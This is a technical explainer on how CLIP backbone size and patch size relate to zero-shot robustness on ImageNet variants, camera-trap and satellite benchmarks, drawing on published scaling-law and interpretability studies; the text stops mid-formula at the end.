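# Backbone size and the robustness of CLIP models to distribution shift

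## What a CLIP backbone is and how robustness is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training computer-vision models on images from the web and the text that accompanies them. OpenAI published the method and its first models in 2021. A CLIP-style model has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a vector of several hundred numbers. Training moves each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The trained model can then classify images into categories it was given no labelled examples of, by comparing each image's vector with the vectors of the category names.

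CLIP-style models became known for keeping much of their accuracy under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training and test images. For example, a wildlife classifier trained on photos from one set of cameras faces such a shift when ecologists install new cameras in another forest. The image encoder, or backbone, comes in many sizes, and models with smaller backbones keep less of their accuracy under shift. How much less they keep, and whether size itself is the reason, depends a good deal on how one defines size and robustness.

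### Contrastive training and zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained both encoders from scratch. At each step the model receives a batch of N pairs and has to work out which caption belongs to which image. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between the vector of image i and the vector of text j (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). The loss is

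$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The left fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption for image i among all N captions, and the right fraction is the probability it gives to the correct image for caption i among all N images. The loss falls as both approach 1. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each image has one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The temperature τ, which the model learns, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07 and capped 1/τ, the factor that multiplies the similarities, at 100. At that cap, a caption whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the probability.

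This loss does not distinguish an animal from its surroundings. If captions about polar bears mostly accompany pictures of ice, then ice helps match an image to its caption, and training encourages the encoder to represent it. A spurious feature is a cue like this, which correlates with the label in training but may not do so in later data.

To classify without further training, which is what "zero-shot" means here, the user writes a short text $t_k$ for each class k, such as "a photo of an ocelot", and computes its vector once. With f for the image encoder and g for the text encoder, the prediction for an image x is

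$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_k)\big).$$

The best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2 percent on ImageNet in this way, about the same as an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. Using the prompt "A photo of a {label}." instead of the class name alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the vectors of 80 different prompts raised it by another 3.5. Prompts alone can therefore change a backbone's zero-shot score by several points, as much as some differences between backbones.

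Users with labelled images can fine-tune the encoder, which changes its weights, or keep it fixed (a "frozen" backbone) and train only a small module on top.

### What the backbone names mean

The OpenAI team trained eight backbones, each for 32 passes over the same data. Five are ResNets, convolutional networks that slide small filters across the image. The number in ResNet-50 counts layers, and names such as RN50x4 and RN50x64 refer to enlarged versions that use about 4 and 64 times as much compute as ResNet-50.

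The other three are vision transformers, or ViTs. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, can classify images very well when it receives each image as a sequence of square patches. In a name such as ViT-B/16, the letter gives the size of the transformer: B for base, L for large, H for huge, and bigG for a still larger one (the "big" keeps it apart from a smaller model with a lower-case g). The number after the slash is the patch size, the side of each square in pixels. Every patch becomes one token, a vector that the network processes together with all the others. An image of side r cut into patches of side p gives (r/p)² tokens, so a 224-pixel image gives 7 × 7 = 49 tokens with 32-pixel patches and 14 × 14 = 196 with 16-pixel patches. (The network adds one token of its own to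 summarise the image, which these counts leave out.)

| Backbone | Image side (pixels) | Layers | Width | Tokens | Image-encoder parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 50 | varies by layer | no patches | 38 million |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 12 | 768 | 49 | 88 million |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 12 | 768 | 196 | 86 million |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 24 | 1,024 | 256 | 304 million |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 336 | 24 | 1,024 | 576 | 304 million |
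| ViT-H/14 | 224 | 32 | 1,280 | 256 | 632 million |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 224 | 48 | 1,664 | 256 | 1,845 million |

Published parameter counts often cover both encoders, so they are higher than counts for the image encoder alone. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) lists 151 million parameters for ViT-B/32, about 63 million of them in the text encoder, and 2.54 billion for the largest model.

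"Size" in this family can refer to parameters, tokens or compute, which do not change in proportion to one another. Going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 quadruples the tokens but leaves the parameter count almost unchanged. The count even falls slightly, because the layer that reads in each patch handles fewer pixels. Cherti and colleagues count 7.4 billion multiply-add operations for one image and one text with ViT-B/32, and 20.6 billion with ViT-B/16. Going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 multiplies the parameters by about 3.5 and the compute by more than four, and also makes the patches slightly smaller. The 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14 has practically the same number of parameters as the standard version and 2.25 times the tokens, but it also had one extra pass of training at the higher resolution.

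So no step between neighbouring OpenAI transformers changes only the parameter count of the image encoder. The step from ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14 comes closer, since both use 256 tokens and Cherti and colleagues trained both on the same two billion public image-text pairs for the same number of samples. But the text encoder also grows, from 12 layers to 24, which changes the vectors for the class names. This probably matters little, because Radford and colleagues found performance less sensitive to the capacity of the text encoder, so they widened it in their larger ResNet models without adding layers.

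Patch size might matter for robustness, for example when an object is small. If an animal takes up a tenth of the width of a camera-trap photo, it is about 22 pixels wide after the photo is resized to 224 pixels. Patches in ViT-B/32 are 32 pixels wide, so a single token may have to represent both the animal and the leaves around it. In ViT-B/16 the patches are 16 pixels wide, so some tokens can represent mostly the animal. This advantage would come from smaller patches rather than more parameters, and it may not show up in measured accuracy.

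### The ImageNet variants

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photos in 1,000 classes, with a standard test set of 50,000 images. Several groups have built alternative test sets with different images for some or all of these classes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) used the five that have become common, and traced CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of its training images.

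| Test set | Images | Classes | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | a new collection made by nearly the same procedure |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | art and other renditions of the objects |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | black-and-white sketches |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 113 | household-type objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
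| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | natural photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified |

Of these sets, ImageNet-V2 looks the most like the original ImageNet to people, who do about equally well on both. ImageNet-A differs from the others because its makers chose images that one particular network misclassified. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that those less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among highly accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A alone can therefore change a model's average over the five sets substantially.

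### Camera traps and satellite images

The ImageNet variants are convenient for testing, but people don't deploy classifiers on them. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with distribution shifts that users face in practice. Two of them, iWildCam and FMoW, matter most for comparing CLIP backbones.

iWildCam holds 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when something warm or moving passes. There are 182 classes, one of which is "empty"; about a third of the photos show no animal. The training set has 129,809 images from 243 traps. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set has 42,791 images from 48 other traps, where the lighting, camera angle, vegetation and mix of species all differ. The in-distribution (ID) test set has 8,154 images from the training traps, taken on different days.

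The main metric is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all species equally, so a rare cat counts as much as the common ocellated turkey. The F1 score for a species combines the share of the model's detections that are right with the share of the animals it finds. The choice of metric has a large effect. Koh and colleagues' baseline, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet rather than on captions, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 in macro F1 between the ID and OOD test sets, while its accuracy fell only from 75.7 to 71.6 percent. Most of the drop in macro F1 is in the rare species. Some of it may also arise because each average covers only the species present in that test set, and the two sets do not contain the same species.

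In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model classifies the use of the land or building at the centre of a satellite image, choosing from 62 categories such as shopping mall or road bridge. The shift is in time, with 76,863 training images from 2002 to 2013 and 22,108 OOD test images from 2016 to 2018. The ID test set has 11,327 images from the same years as the training set but from other locations. The main metric is worst-region accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania).

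The baseline's average accuracy (a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network) fell from 59.7 to 53.0 percent across the time shift, while its worst-region accuracy fell from 58.3 to 32.3 percent. Africa was the worst region in the later years but had been one of the two best in the earlier years, at 69.1 percent, so accuracy there fell even more than worst-region accuracy did. When Koh and colleagues trained on the same number of images but took half of them from the later period, worst-region accuracy on the later images rose to 48.6 percent. Much of the loss therefore comes from the shift, not just from the later African images being harder.

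On each of the two benchmarks, the OOD score had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points across three training runs that differed only in their random seed, so a one-point advantage for a larger backbone in a single run is weak evidence.

### Three measures of robustness

The simplest measure is OOD accuracy, the accuracy on the shifted images. It is usually what matters to someone choosing a model for a new camera trap. However, it does not separate robustness from general competence, since a better classifier tends to be more accurate on both shifted and unshifted images.

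The ID-to-OOD drop, acc_ID − acc_OOD, is meant to separate robustness from general competence. Taori and colleagues illustrate how it differs from OOD accuracy with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80 to 75 percent and the other from 90 to 76 percent. The second model has higher OOD accuracy but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

The drop in accuracy is a flawed measure of robustness because it depends on a model's starting accuracy. A model near 100 percent loses few points unless the shift is severe. Suppose a shift always divides the odds of a correct answer by three. A model at 60 percent has odds of 1.5 to 1, which fall to 0.5 to 1, or 33 percent, a drop of 27 points. A model at 90 percent falls to 75 percent, a drop of 15 points, and a model at 98 percent drops by under 4 points. The most accurate model looks seven times as robust as the least accurate, even though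 the shift changed the odds by the same factor for all three. A model at 10 percent loses only 6 points, so an improvement from very low accuracy can make the drop larger. A bigger backbone may therefore show a smaller or larger drop only because its starting accuracy is different.

Researchers deal with this by plotting accuracies on a logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) is the logarithm of the odds. On that scale the three drops above have equal length. When Taori and colleagues plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models in this way, with ImageNet accuracy on one axis and accuracy on a shifted test set on the other, the models lay close to a straight line for several of the shifts, and almost exactly on one for ImageNet-V2. They defined the effective robustness of a model f as its height above that line:

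$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big).$$

Here β is the trend fitted to the baseline models, which converts an ID accuracy into the OOD accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model that good. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted it for the average of the five ImageNet variants and obtained

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = 0.76\,\mathrm{logit}(x) - 1.49.$$

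The measures can give different results for the same models. In an invented example, a small backbone scores 70 percent on ImageNet and 50 percent on the shifted sets, while a large one scores 80 and 59.3 percent. The formula gives an expected OOD accuracy of 30.0 percent for the small model and 39.3 percent for the large one, so each is 20 points above the line.

| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop | Expected OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
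|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small backbone | 70.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Large backbone | 80.0 | 59.3 | 20.7 | 39.3 | 20.0 |

The larger model is the better choice under shift because its OOD accuracy is more than 9 points higher. Its accuracy drops slightly more from ID to OOD data, but its effective robustness is the same because the trend predicts all of its OOD gain from its higher ID accuracy. This was typical of the ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues studied, where changing the architecture mostly moved a model along the trend line and seldom above it. So the higher accuracy of larger CLIP backbones on shifted images does not yet establish that size increases effective robustness.

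Effective robustness can fall steeply while accuracy on shifted images barely changes. This happened when Radford and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to fit a linear classifier to the frozen vectors of their best model. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, and average accuracy under shift fell slightly.

Effective robustness is also an imperfect measure because it depends on the baseline. The line fitted for ImageNet does not apply to camera traps or satellite images, which need a new line fitted to enough comparable models. ImageNet-A does not follow a single straight line. The value of effective robustness also depends on how accuracy is calculated. Taori and colleagues compute ID accuracy only on the ImageNet classes that the shifted set shares, whereas Crabbé and colleagues compare plain ImageNet accuracy with the average accuracy on all five variants.

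Zero-shot CLIP was never trained on ImageNet itself, so calling ImageNet its "in-distribution" test set is a convention. Crabbé and colleagues cite work by Shi and others that added YFCC-15M, a set of web photos, as a reference distribution alongside ImageNet. By that measure, none of the models in the study, including the CLIP models, was significantly more robust than the rest.

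## Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet variants as CLIP models grow

Larger CLIP models are more accurate on all five ImageNet variants, and on average their accuracy improves more on the variants than on ImageNet itself. The most systematic evidence comes from Cherti and colleagues, who trained 29 models with OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP. Their backbones ranged from ViT-B/32 to ViT-g/14, and their datasets contained 80 million, 400 million or about 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, an organisation that publishes links to web images with their captions. Each training run used 3, 13 or 34 billion samples, counting repeats. They trained the three smaller backbones on all nine combinations of dataset and training length, but trained the two largest only once each because all nine runs would have taken too much compute.

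The study's *Supplementary* has the zero-shot accuracy (in percent) of the best-trained model of each size, all on the 2-billion-pair dataset:

| Backbone | Samples | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 34 billion | 66.5 | 58.2 | 76.5 | 53.7 | 48.8 | 25.4 | 52.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34 billion | 70.2 | 62.3 | 80.6 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 38.2 | 58.7 |
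| ViT-L/14 | 34 billion | 75.2 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 67.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | 34 billion | 78.0 | 70.8 | 89.3 | 66.6 | 69.7 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| ViT-g/14 | 13 billion | 76.7 | 69.6 | 88.7 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 57.1 | 69.6 |

From ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, accuracy rises by 11.5 points on ImageNet and by an average of 18.6 points on the variants. The gap between ImageNet and the variants shrinks from 14.0 to 6.8 points. ViT-g/14 is larger than ViT-H/14 but slightly worse on every test set, probably because it was trained on fewer than half as many samples.

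The gains vary widely between the variants. Going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.8 on ImageNet and by slightly less, about 1.7, on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. The odds rise more on the other variants, by a factor of 2.4 on ObjectNet, 2.6 on ImageNet-R and 4.3 on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A accounts for more than a third of the rise in the average.

Chance and leaked test images do not explain gaps of this size. Two ViT-B/32 models that Cherti and colleagues trained with identical settings differed by 0.4 points on ImageNet. A search of the 400-million-pair dataset found near-duplicates of about 4 percent of the images in ImageNet-R and 5 percent of those in ImageNet-Sketch, but removing these images from the test sets changed the accuracy of ViT-H/14 by about 0.1 points or less.

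### What ten times the compute does to the error

Cherti and colleagues summarised their results as power laws of the form $E = \beta C^{\alpha}$, where $E$ is the error rate as a fraction and $C$ is the training compute. They calculated compute as the billions of multiply-add operations for one image-text pair times the number of samples seen. They fitted one curve to their own models and another to OpenAI's three vision transformers at 224 pixels.

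| Models | Test images | Fitted error | Error after a tenfold rise in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | ImageNet | $5.86\,C^{-0.11}$ | 78% of its former value |
| OpenCLIP | five variants | $11.61\,C^{-0.13}$ | 74% |
| OpenAI | ImageNet | $23.18\,C^{-0.16}$ | 69% |
| OpenAI | five variants | $211.66\,C^{-0.24}$ | 58% |

The last column is 10 raised to the exponent. If a model gets 40 percent of the variant images wrong, the OpenCLIP curve predicts that ten times the compute would cut its error to about 30 percent, and the OpenAI curve predicts 23 percent. Halving the error would take about 200 times the compute on the OpenCLIP curve and about 18 times on the OpenAI curve.

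These curves describe the best models at each level of compute, and some ways of using ten times more compute fall short of the predicted gain. ViT-L/14 needs 12 times as much compute per sample as ViT-B/32. When both are trained on 2 billion pairs for 34 billion samples, the larger model's error on the variants is 32 percent lower. Training ViT-L/14 on the same pairs for 34 billion samples instead of 3 billion cuts its error by 24 percent. The same extension for ViT-B/32 on 80 million pairs cuts its error by 8 percent, since the model sees each pair more than 400 times.

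The OpenAI curve is based on only three models, but a more closely matched comparison supports the idea that OpenAI's models gain more from size. Crabbé and colleagues evaluated ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 models trained on OpenAI's 400 million private image-text pairs and on LAION's 400 million public ones. Each model saw about 13 billion samples during training. Average accuracy on the variants was 22 points higher for the larger model with OpenAI's data (72 percent versus 50) and 16 points higher with LAION's (64 percent versus 48).

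Cherti and colleagues suspect that training data explains the difference between OpenAI's models and those trained on LAION. OpenAI's selection procedure may have favoured images that resemble ImageNet, whereas LAION used an OpenAI ViT-B/32 to select matching image-text pairs. The main difference in the training recipes was batch size, and changing it altered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. Nobody outside OpenAI can test the data explanation directly, because OpenAI's dataset is private.

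### Along the trend or above it

Higher accuracy on the variants does not necessarily mean higher effective robustness. In 2021, OpenAI first evaluated CLIP on the five variants and two other shifted test sets made from video frames. Every zero-shot CLIP model was far more accurate under shift than the trend for ImageNet-trained models predicted, and the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift was up to 75 percent smaller.

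The advantage grows with model size. The table below applies Crabbé and colleagues' baseline to their accuracies for OpenAI's models (rounded to whole percentages) and to the OpenCLIP models trained for 34 billion samples.

| Model | ImageNet | Five variants | Expected on the variants | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ResNet-50 | 60 | 44 | 23 | 21 |
| OpenAI ResNet-101 | 62 | 49 | 25 | 24 |
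| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 63 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 68 | 60 | 29 | 31 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 75 | 72 | 34 | 38 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 27.5 | 25 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 70.2 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 28 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.2 | 67.6 | 34.4 | 33 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 78.0 | 71.1 | 37.1 | 34 |

This increase also appears when accuracy is expressed as odds, so it is not an artefact of measuring in percentage points. The odds of a correct answer on the variants are 2.9 times what the baseline predicts for the OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and 4.2 times for ViT-H/14. Larger CLIP models are therefore more robust by the usual definition.

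But the baseline consists of models trained on ImageNet, so the increase could come from anything that makes a CLIP model more accurate. A fairer test of size is to compare CLIP models with one another. Cherti and colleagues left a scaling law that controls for ImageNet accuracy to later work, but their tables allow a rough check. A straight line fitted on the logit scale to all 29 models, with ImageNet accuracy as ID and the average of the variants as OOD, is

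$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx 1.20\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) - 0.64.$$

Every model lies within about two percentage points of this line, whatever its size, dataset or training length. For example, a ViT-B/16 trained on 400 million pairs for 34 billion samples reached 69.0 percent on ImageNet and 57.1 percent on the variants. A ViT-L/14 trained on 2 billion pairs for only 3 billion samples reached 68.9 and 57.6 percent. The larger model needed much less training to reach about the same ImageNet accuracy, but it was hardly more robust, scoring only 0.5 points higher on the variants.

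The line relating CLIP models' accuracy on the variants to their ImageNet accuracy is steeper than the baseline, whose slope is 0.76. Effective robustness therefore rises with model size, but it would also rise if a small model improved through longer training or more data. At equal ImageNet accuracy, the ViT-L/14 models score on average one or two points higher on the variants than the ViT-B/32 models, depending on whether one fits a single line or a separate parallel line for each size. The best models of these two sizes differ by 15 points on the variants, so most of that gap reflects higher overall accuracy, and little of it is a benefit of size specific to shifted images.

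The line describes models trained on LAION's data. Among the models trained on OpenAI's data, the larger ones rise above it, with ViT-B/32 on the line, ViT-B/16 about 3 points above it and ViT-L/14 about 5. Three models are too few to establish a separate trend for OpenAI's data. They also all had the same training length, so they cannot be used to check whether more training would have raised a smaller OpenAI model relative to the line.

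Fine-tuning on ImageNet, which lowers effective robustness, complicates the picture. In OpenAI's evaluation, a classifier trained on 16 labelled images per class matched the zero-shot model on ImageNet but did worse under shift. Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned whole image encoders that they had trained on 2 billion pairs, and the small one lost far more on ImageNet-R. ViT-B/32 went from 76.5 to 59.2 percent, while ViT-H/14 went from 89.3 to 83.3 percent. (They tuned the learning rate and other settings for each size.)

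Crabbé and colleagues found a similar difference when they fine-tuned models trained on the same dataset. Average accuracy on the variants fell by 6 points for ViT-B/32 and not at all for ViT-L/14. However, OpenAI's three transformers each lost 5 points, and the three trained on 400 million LAION pairs lost none. So small backbones do not always lose more robustness in fine-tuning, and the pretraining data seems to affect whether they do.

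### Scaling laws and models since 2022

The results of Cherti and colleagues are now several years old, and later work has revised their curves. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, trained models in 15 combinations of size and patch size, from ViT-S/32 to ViT-H/14, for between 1.28 million and 3 billion samples. They criticise the earlier study for using only three training lengths, the longest of which repeated even the largest dataset about 17 times. Repeated samples teach a model less than new ones, which distorts a curve meant to predict larger runs. Nezhurina and colleagues kept repetition below three times and fitted

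$$E(C) = A\,(C+B)^{-\alpha} + E_\infty.$$

B matters only at very low compute, where the model is close to guessing. $E_\infty$ is the error that remains however much compute one adds. For CLIP models trained on DataComp-1.4B, an open dataset of 1.4 billion pairs, the ImageNet fit has A = 57.9, α = 0.227 and $E_\infty$ = 0.111, with C in billions of floating-point operations. (One multiply-add counts as two of these.)

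In this formula, each tenfold rise in compute removes a smaller share of the error than the last. Going from 10¹¹ to 10¹² lowers the predicted error by a quarter, from 29.5 to 22.0 percent, and the next tenfold rise lowers it by a fifth, to 17.6 percent. A simple power law like that of Cherti and colleagues predicts the same percentage reduction every time. When Nezhurina and colleagues left their highest-compute runs out of the fit and tried to predict them, the formula that includes an error no amount of compute removes was more accurate than the one that doesn't. It also predicted 79.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet for a model outside the study, a ViT-L/14 that another group had trained on DataComp for 12.8 billion samples, and the model reached 79.2 percent.

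The best use of more compute is not always a larger model. Nezhurina and colleagues estimate that, for the compute used to train that ViT-L/14, the best model would have 279 million parameters in total, about two thirds as many, and would train on 23 billion samples. They predict that it would reach 79.4 percent, practically the same accuracy as the ViT-L/14. Small models stop improving sooner than large ones, but large models need many samples to overtake them.

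The study mainly aimed to compare CLIP with MaMMUT, which trains a model to write captions as well as match them with images. CLIP was better in small runs, but MaMMUT overtook it between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ billion operations. The upper end of that range is roughly the compute needed to train a ViT-B/16 on 2.4 billion samples. From 10¹¹ to 10¹² billion operations, predicted ImageNet error falls by 31 percent for MaMMUT and 25 percent for CLIP. The average over the five variants showed the same pattern, with MaMMUT ahead at high compute. The gain from scale therefore also depends on the training objective.

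The study also lists ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracy for recent models with image encoders in the same size class. The models below all process 256 patches per image.

| Model | Training pairs | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | private, 400 million | 75.5 | 69.8 |
| DataComp ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 72.1 |
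| OpenMaMMUT ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1.4 billion | 80.3 | 73.8 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | private, 10 billion | 80.4 | 73.8 |
| DFN ViT-L/14 | filtered web data, 2 billion | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | private, 10 billion | 82.4 | 76.7 |

Within this one size, accuracy varies by 7 points on ImageNet and 9 on ImageNet-V2. The step from ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14 in the OpenCLIP study gained only about 3 points on each. In 2022, Cherti and colleagues predicted 81.9 percent on ImageNet for a ViT-G/14 with 2.5 billion parameters that had seen 68 billion samples. SigLIP 2 exceeds that with a far smaller encoder. (The DFN result has a caveat, since the model that selected its training data had itself learned from ImageNet.)

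SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are Google's versions of CLIP. The original SigLIP changed the loss so that the model scores each image-text pair separately instead of choosing among all the captions in a batch. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained CLIP and SigLIP on the same data, SigLIP improved with scale no faster than CLIP and possibly more slowly. The new loss therefore probably doesn't explain SigLIP's lead in the table, which is more likely due to its larger dataset and 40 billion training samples. ImageNet-V2 is the variant closest to ImageNet, so these figures are weak evidence of how the newer models handle sketches or unusual backgrounds.

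### Features inside five backbones

Any difference in robustness between large and small backbones might show up in their image vectors. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé and colleagues looked for signs of robustness in the image vectors of ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. For each backbone, they compared two properties of the vectors between robust zero-shot CLIP models and less robust models. The less robust models included fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP models and, for every backbone except ViT-L/14, models trained only on ImageNet.

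The first is whether a few entries of the vector are far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues call these entries outlier features and detect them with the kurtosis, which for an image vector h with d entries is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries. The fourth power makes a few extreme entries dominate the sum. Normally distributed entries give a value of about 3, and much higher values indicate outlier features. Averaged over the ImageNet test images, the kurtosis was well above 3 for many of the robust models and about 3 for all those trained only on ImageNet or its captions. It fell when the researchers fine-tuned a robust model.

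The second property is the number of concepts in the vectors. Crabbé and colleagues used 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as "street", "flower" or "swirly". They counted a concept as present if some direction in the vector space almost perfectly separated images with the concept from images without it (average precision of at least 0.9). Zero-shot CLIP models had more concepts than models trained on ImageNet labels. But some CLIP models trained only on ImageNet photos and their captions also had many concepts, and those models were not robust. The number of concepts seems to reflect training on varied text more than it reflects robustness.

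These comparisons hold the backbone fixed, so they bear on why models of the same size differ in robustness. The study contains no analysis by size, and the few figures that allow a comparison between sizes are inconclusive. For CoCa, which combines matching with captioning, the zero-shot ViT-B/32 has a kurtosis of 12.0, an effective robustness of 24 points and 674 concepts, while ViT-L/14 has 15.5, 34 points and 747 concepts. All three measures are higher for the larger model, but there are only two models, and larger CLIP-style models usually have longer vectors, which allow a higher kurtosis in any case.

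In OpenAI's models, the number of concepts per direction is not closely related to robustness. ViT-B/32 averages 14.1 and ViT-B/16 averages 14.5, although their accuracy on the ImageNet variants differs by 10 points. ResNet-101 averages only 3.5 but is about as accurate and robust as ViT-B/32.

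## ViT-B/32 against ViT-B/16: finer patches at equal parameter count

Comparing OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 comes close to isolating the effect of patch size. The two models have the same training data, depth and width and almost the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/16 divides each image into 196 patches instead of 49.

### The gap on each variant

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, list the zero-shot accuracy (in percent) of both models:

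| Test set | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | Gain in points | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4 | 68.3 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.3 | 77.6 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3 | 48.3 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 44.5 | 54.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4 | 50.1 | 18.7 | 2.2 |
| Average of the five variants | 48.7 | 58.4 | 9.7 | 1.5 |

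The average gain on the variants is 9.7 points, about twice the gain on ImageNet. Without ImageNet-A, which contributes almost two fifths of the total, the average gain is 7.5 points. The line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the variants for LAION-trained CLIP models predicts 6.5 of the 9.7 points from the ImageNet gain alone, which leaves about 3 points that better general accuracy does not account for. When Cherti and colleagues trained the same two architectures on 2 billion LAION pairs, the gap was smaller, at 3.7 points on ImageNet and 6.2 on the variants.

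A fair comparison of patch sizes requires models trained on the same data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) lists results for two ViT-B/32 models, one trained on OpenAI's data and one on about 400 million LAION pairs. They differ by less than half a point on ImageNet, but the OpenAI model scores 31.4 percent on ImageNet-A and the LAION model 21.6. On ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION model scores 49.4 percent and the OpenAI model 42.3. Comparing a LAION ViT-B/32 with an OpenAI ViT-B/16 would exaggerate the effect of patch size on ImageNet-A by about ten points.

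Fine-tuning on ImageNet does not close the gap between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. Kim and colleagues report that, after ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy on the variants was 44.2 percent for ViT-B/32 and 52.8 percent for ViT-B/16. With their own method, which trains small added modules and blends them into the original weights, the averages were 54.3 and 64.8 percent. ViT-B/32 trained this way was still less accurate on the variants than ViT-B/16 without fine-tuning, although it was nine points more accurate on ImageNet.

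### What a coarse patch can hide

The usual explanation for the gap is that large patches blur small or partly hidden objects. This can happen in two ways.

The first is a loss of detail. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token by multiplying the patch's colour values by a learned matrix. In both models a token has 768 numbers. A 16-pixel patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, so the token has room for all of them. A 32-pixel patch has 3,072, so the first layer has to discard some information. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so most of the loss is in fine detail such as the texture of fur.

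Second, a single patch can mix an object with its background, such as an animal's ear with leaves. Later layers exchange information between tokens through attention, which weights each token as a whole and adds up the results, so the model cannot give the ear a high weight and the leaves a low one. It can partly undo the mixing because it computes attention several times in parallel and can read different features from a token each time.

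How often a patch shows nothing but the object depends on the object's size. For a rectangular object of width w and height h at a random position, the expected number of patches of side p that lie entirely inside it is

$$\left(\frac{w}{p}-1\right)\left(\frac{h}{p}-1\right),$$

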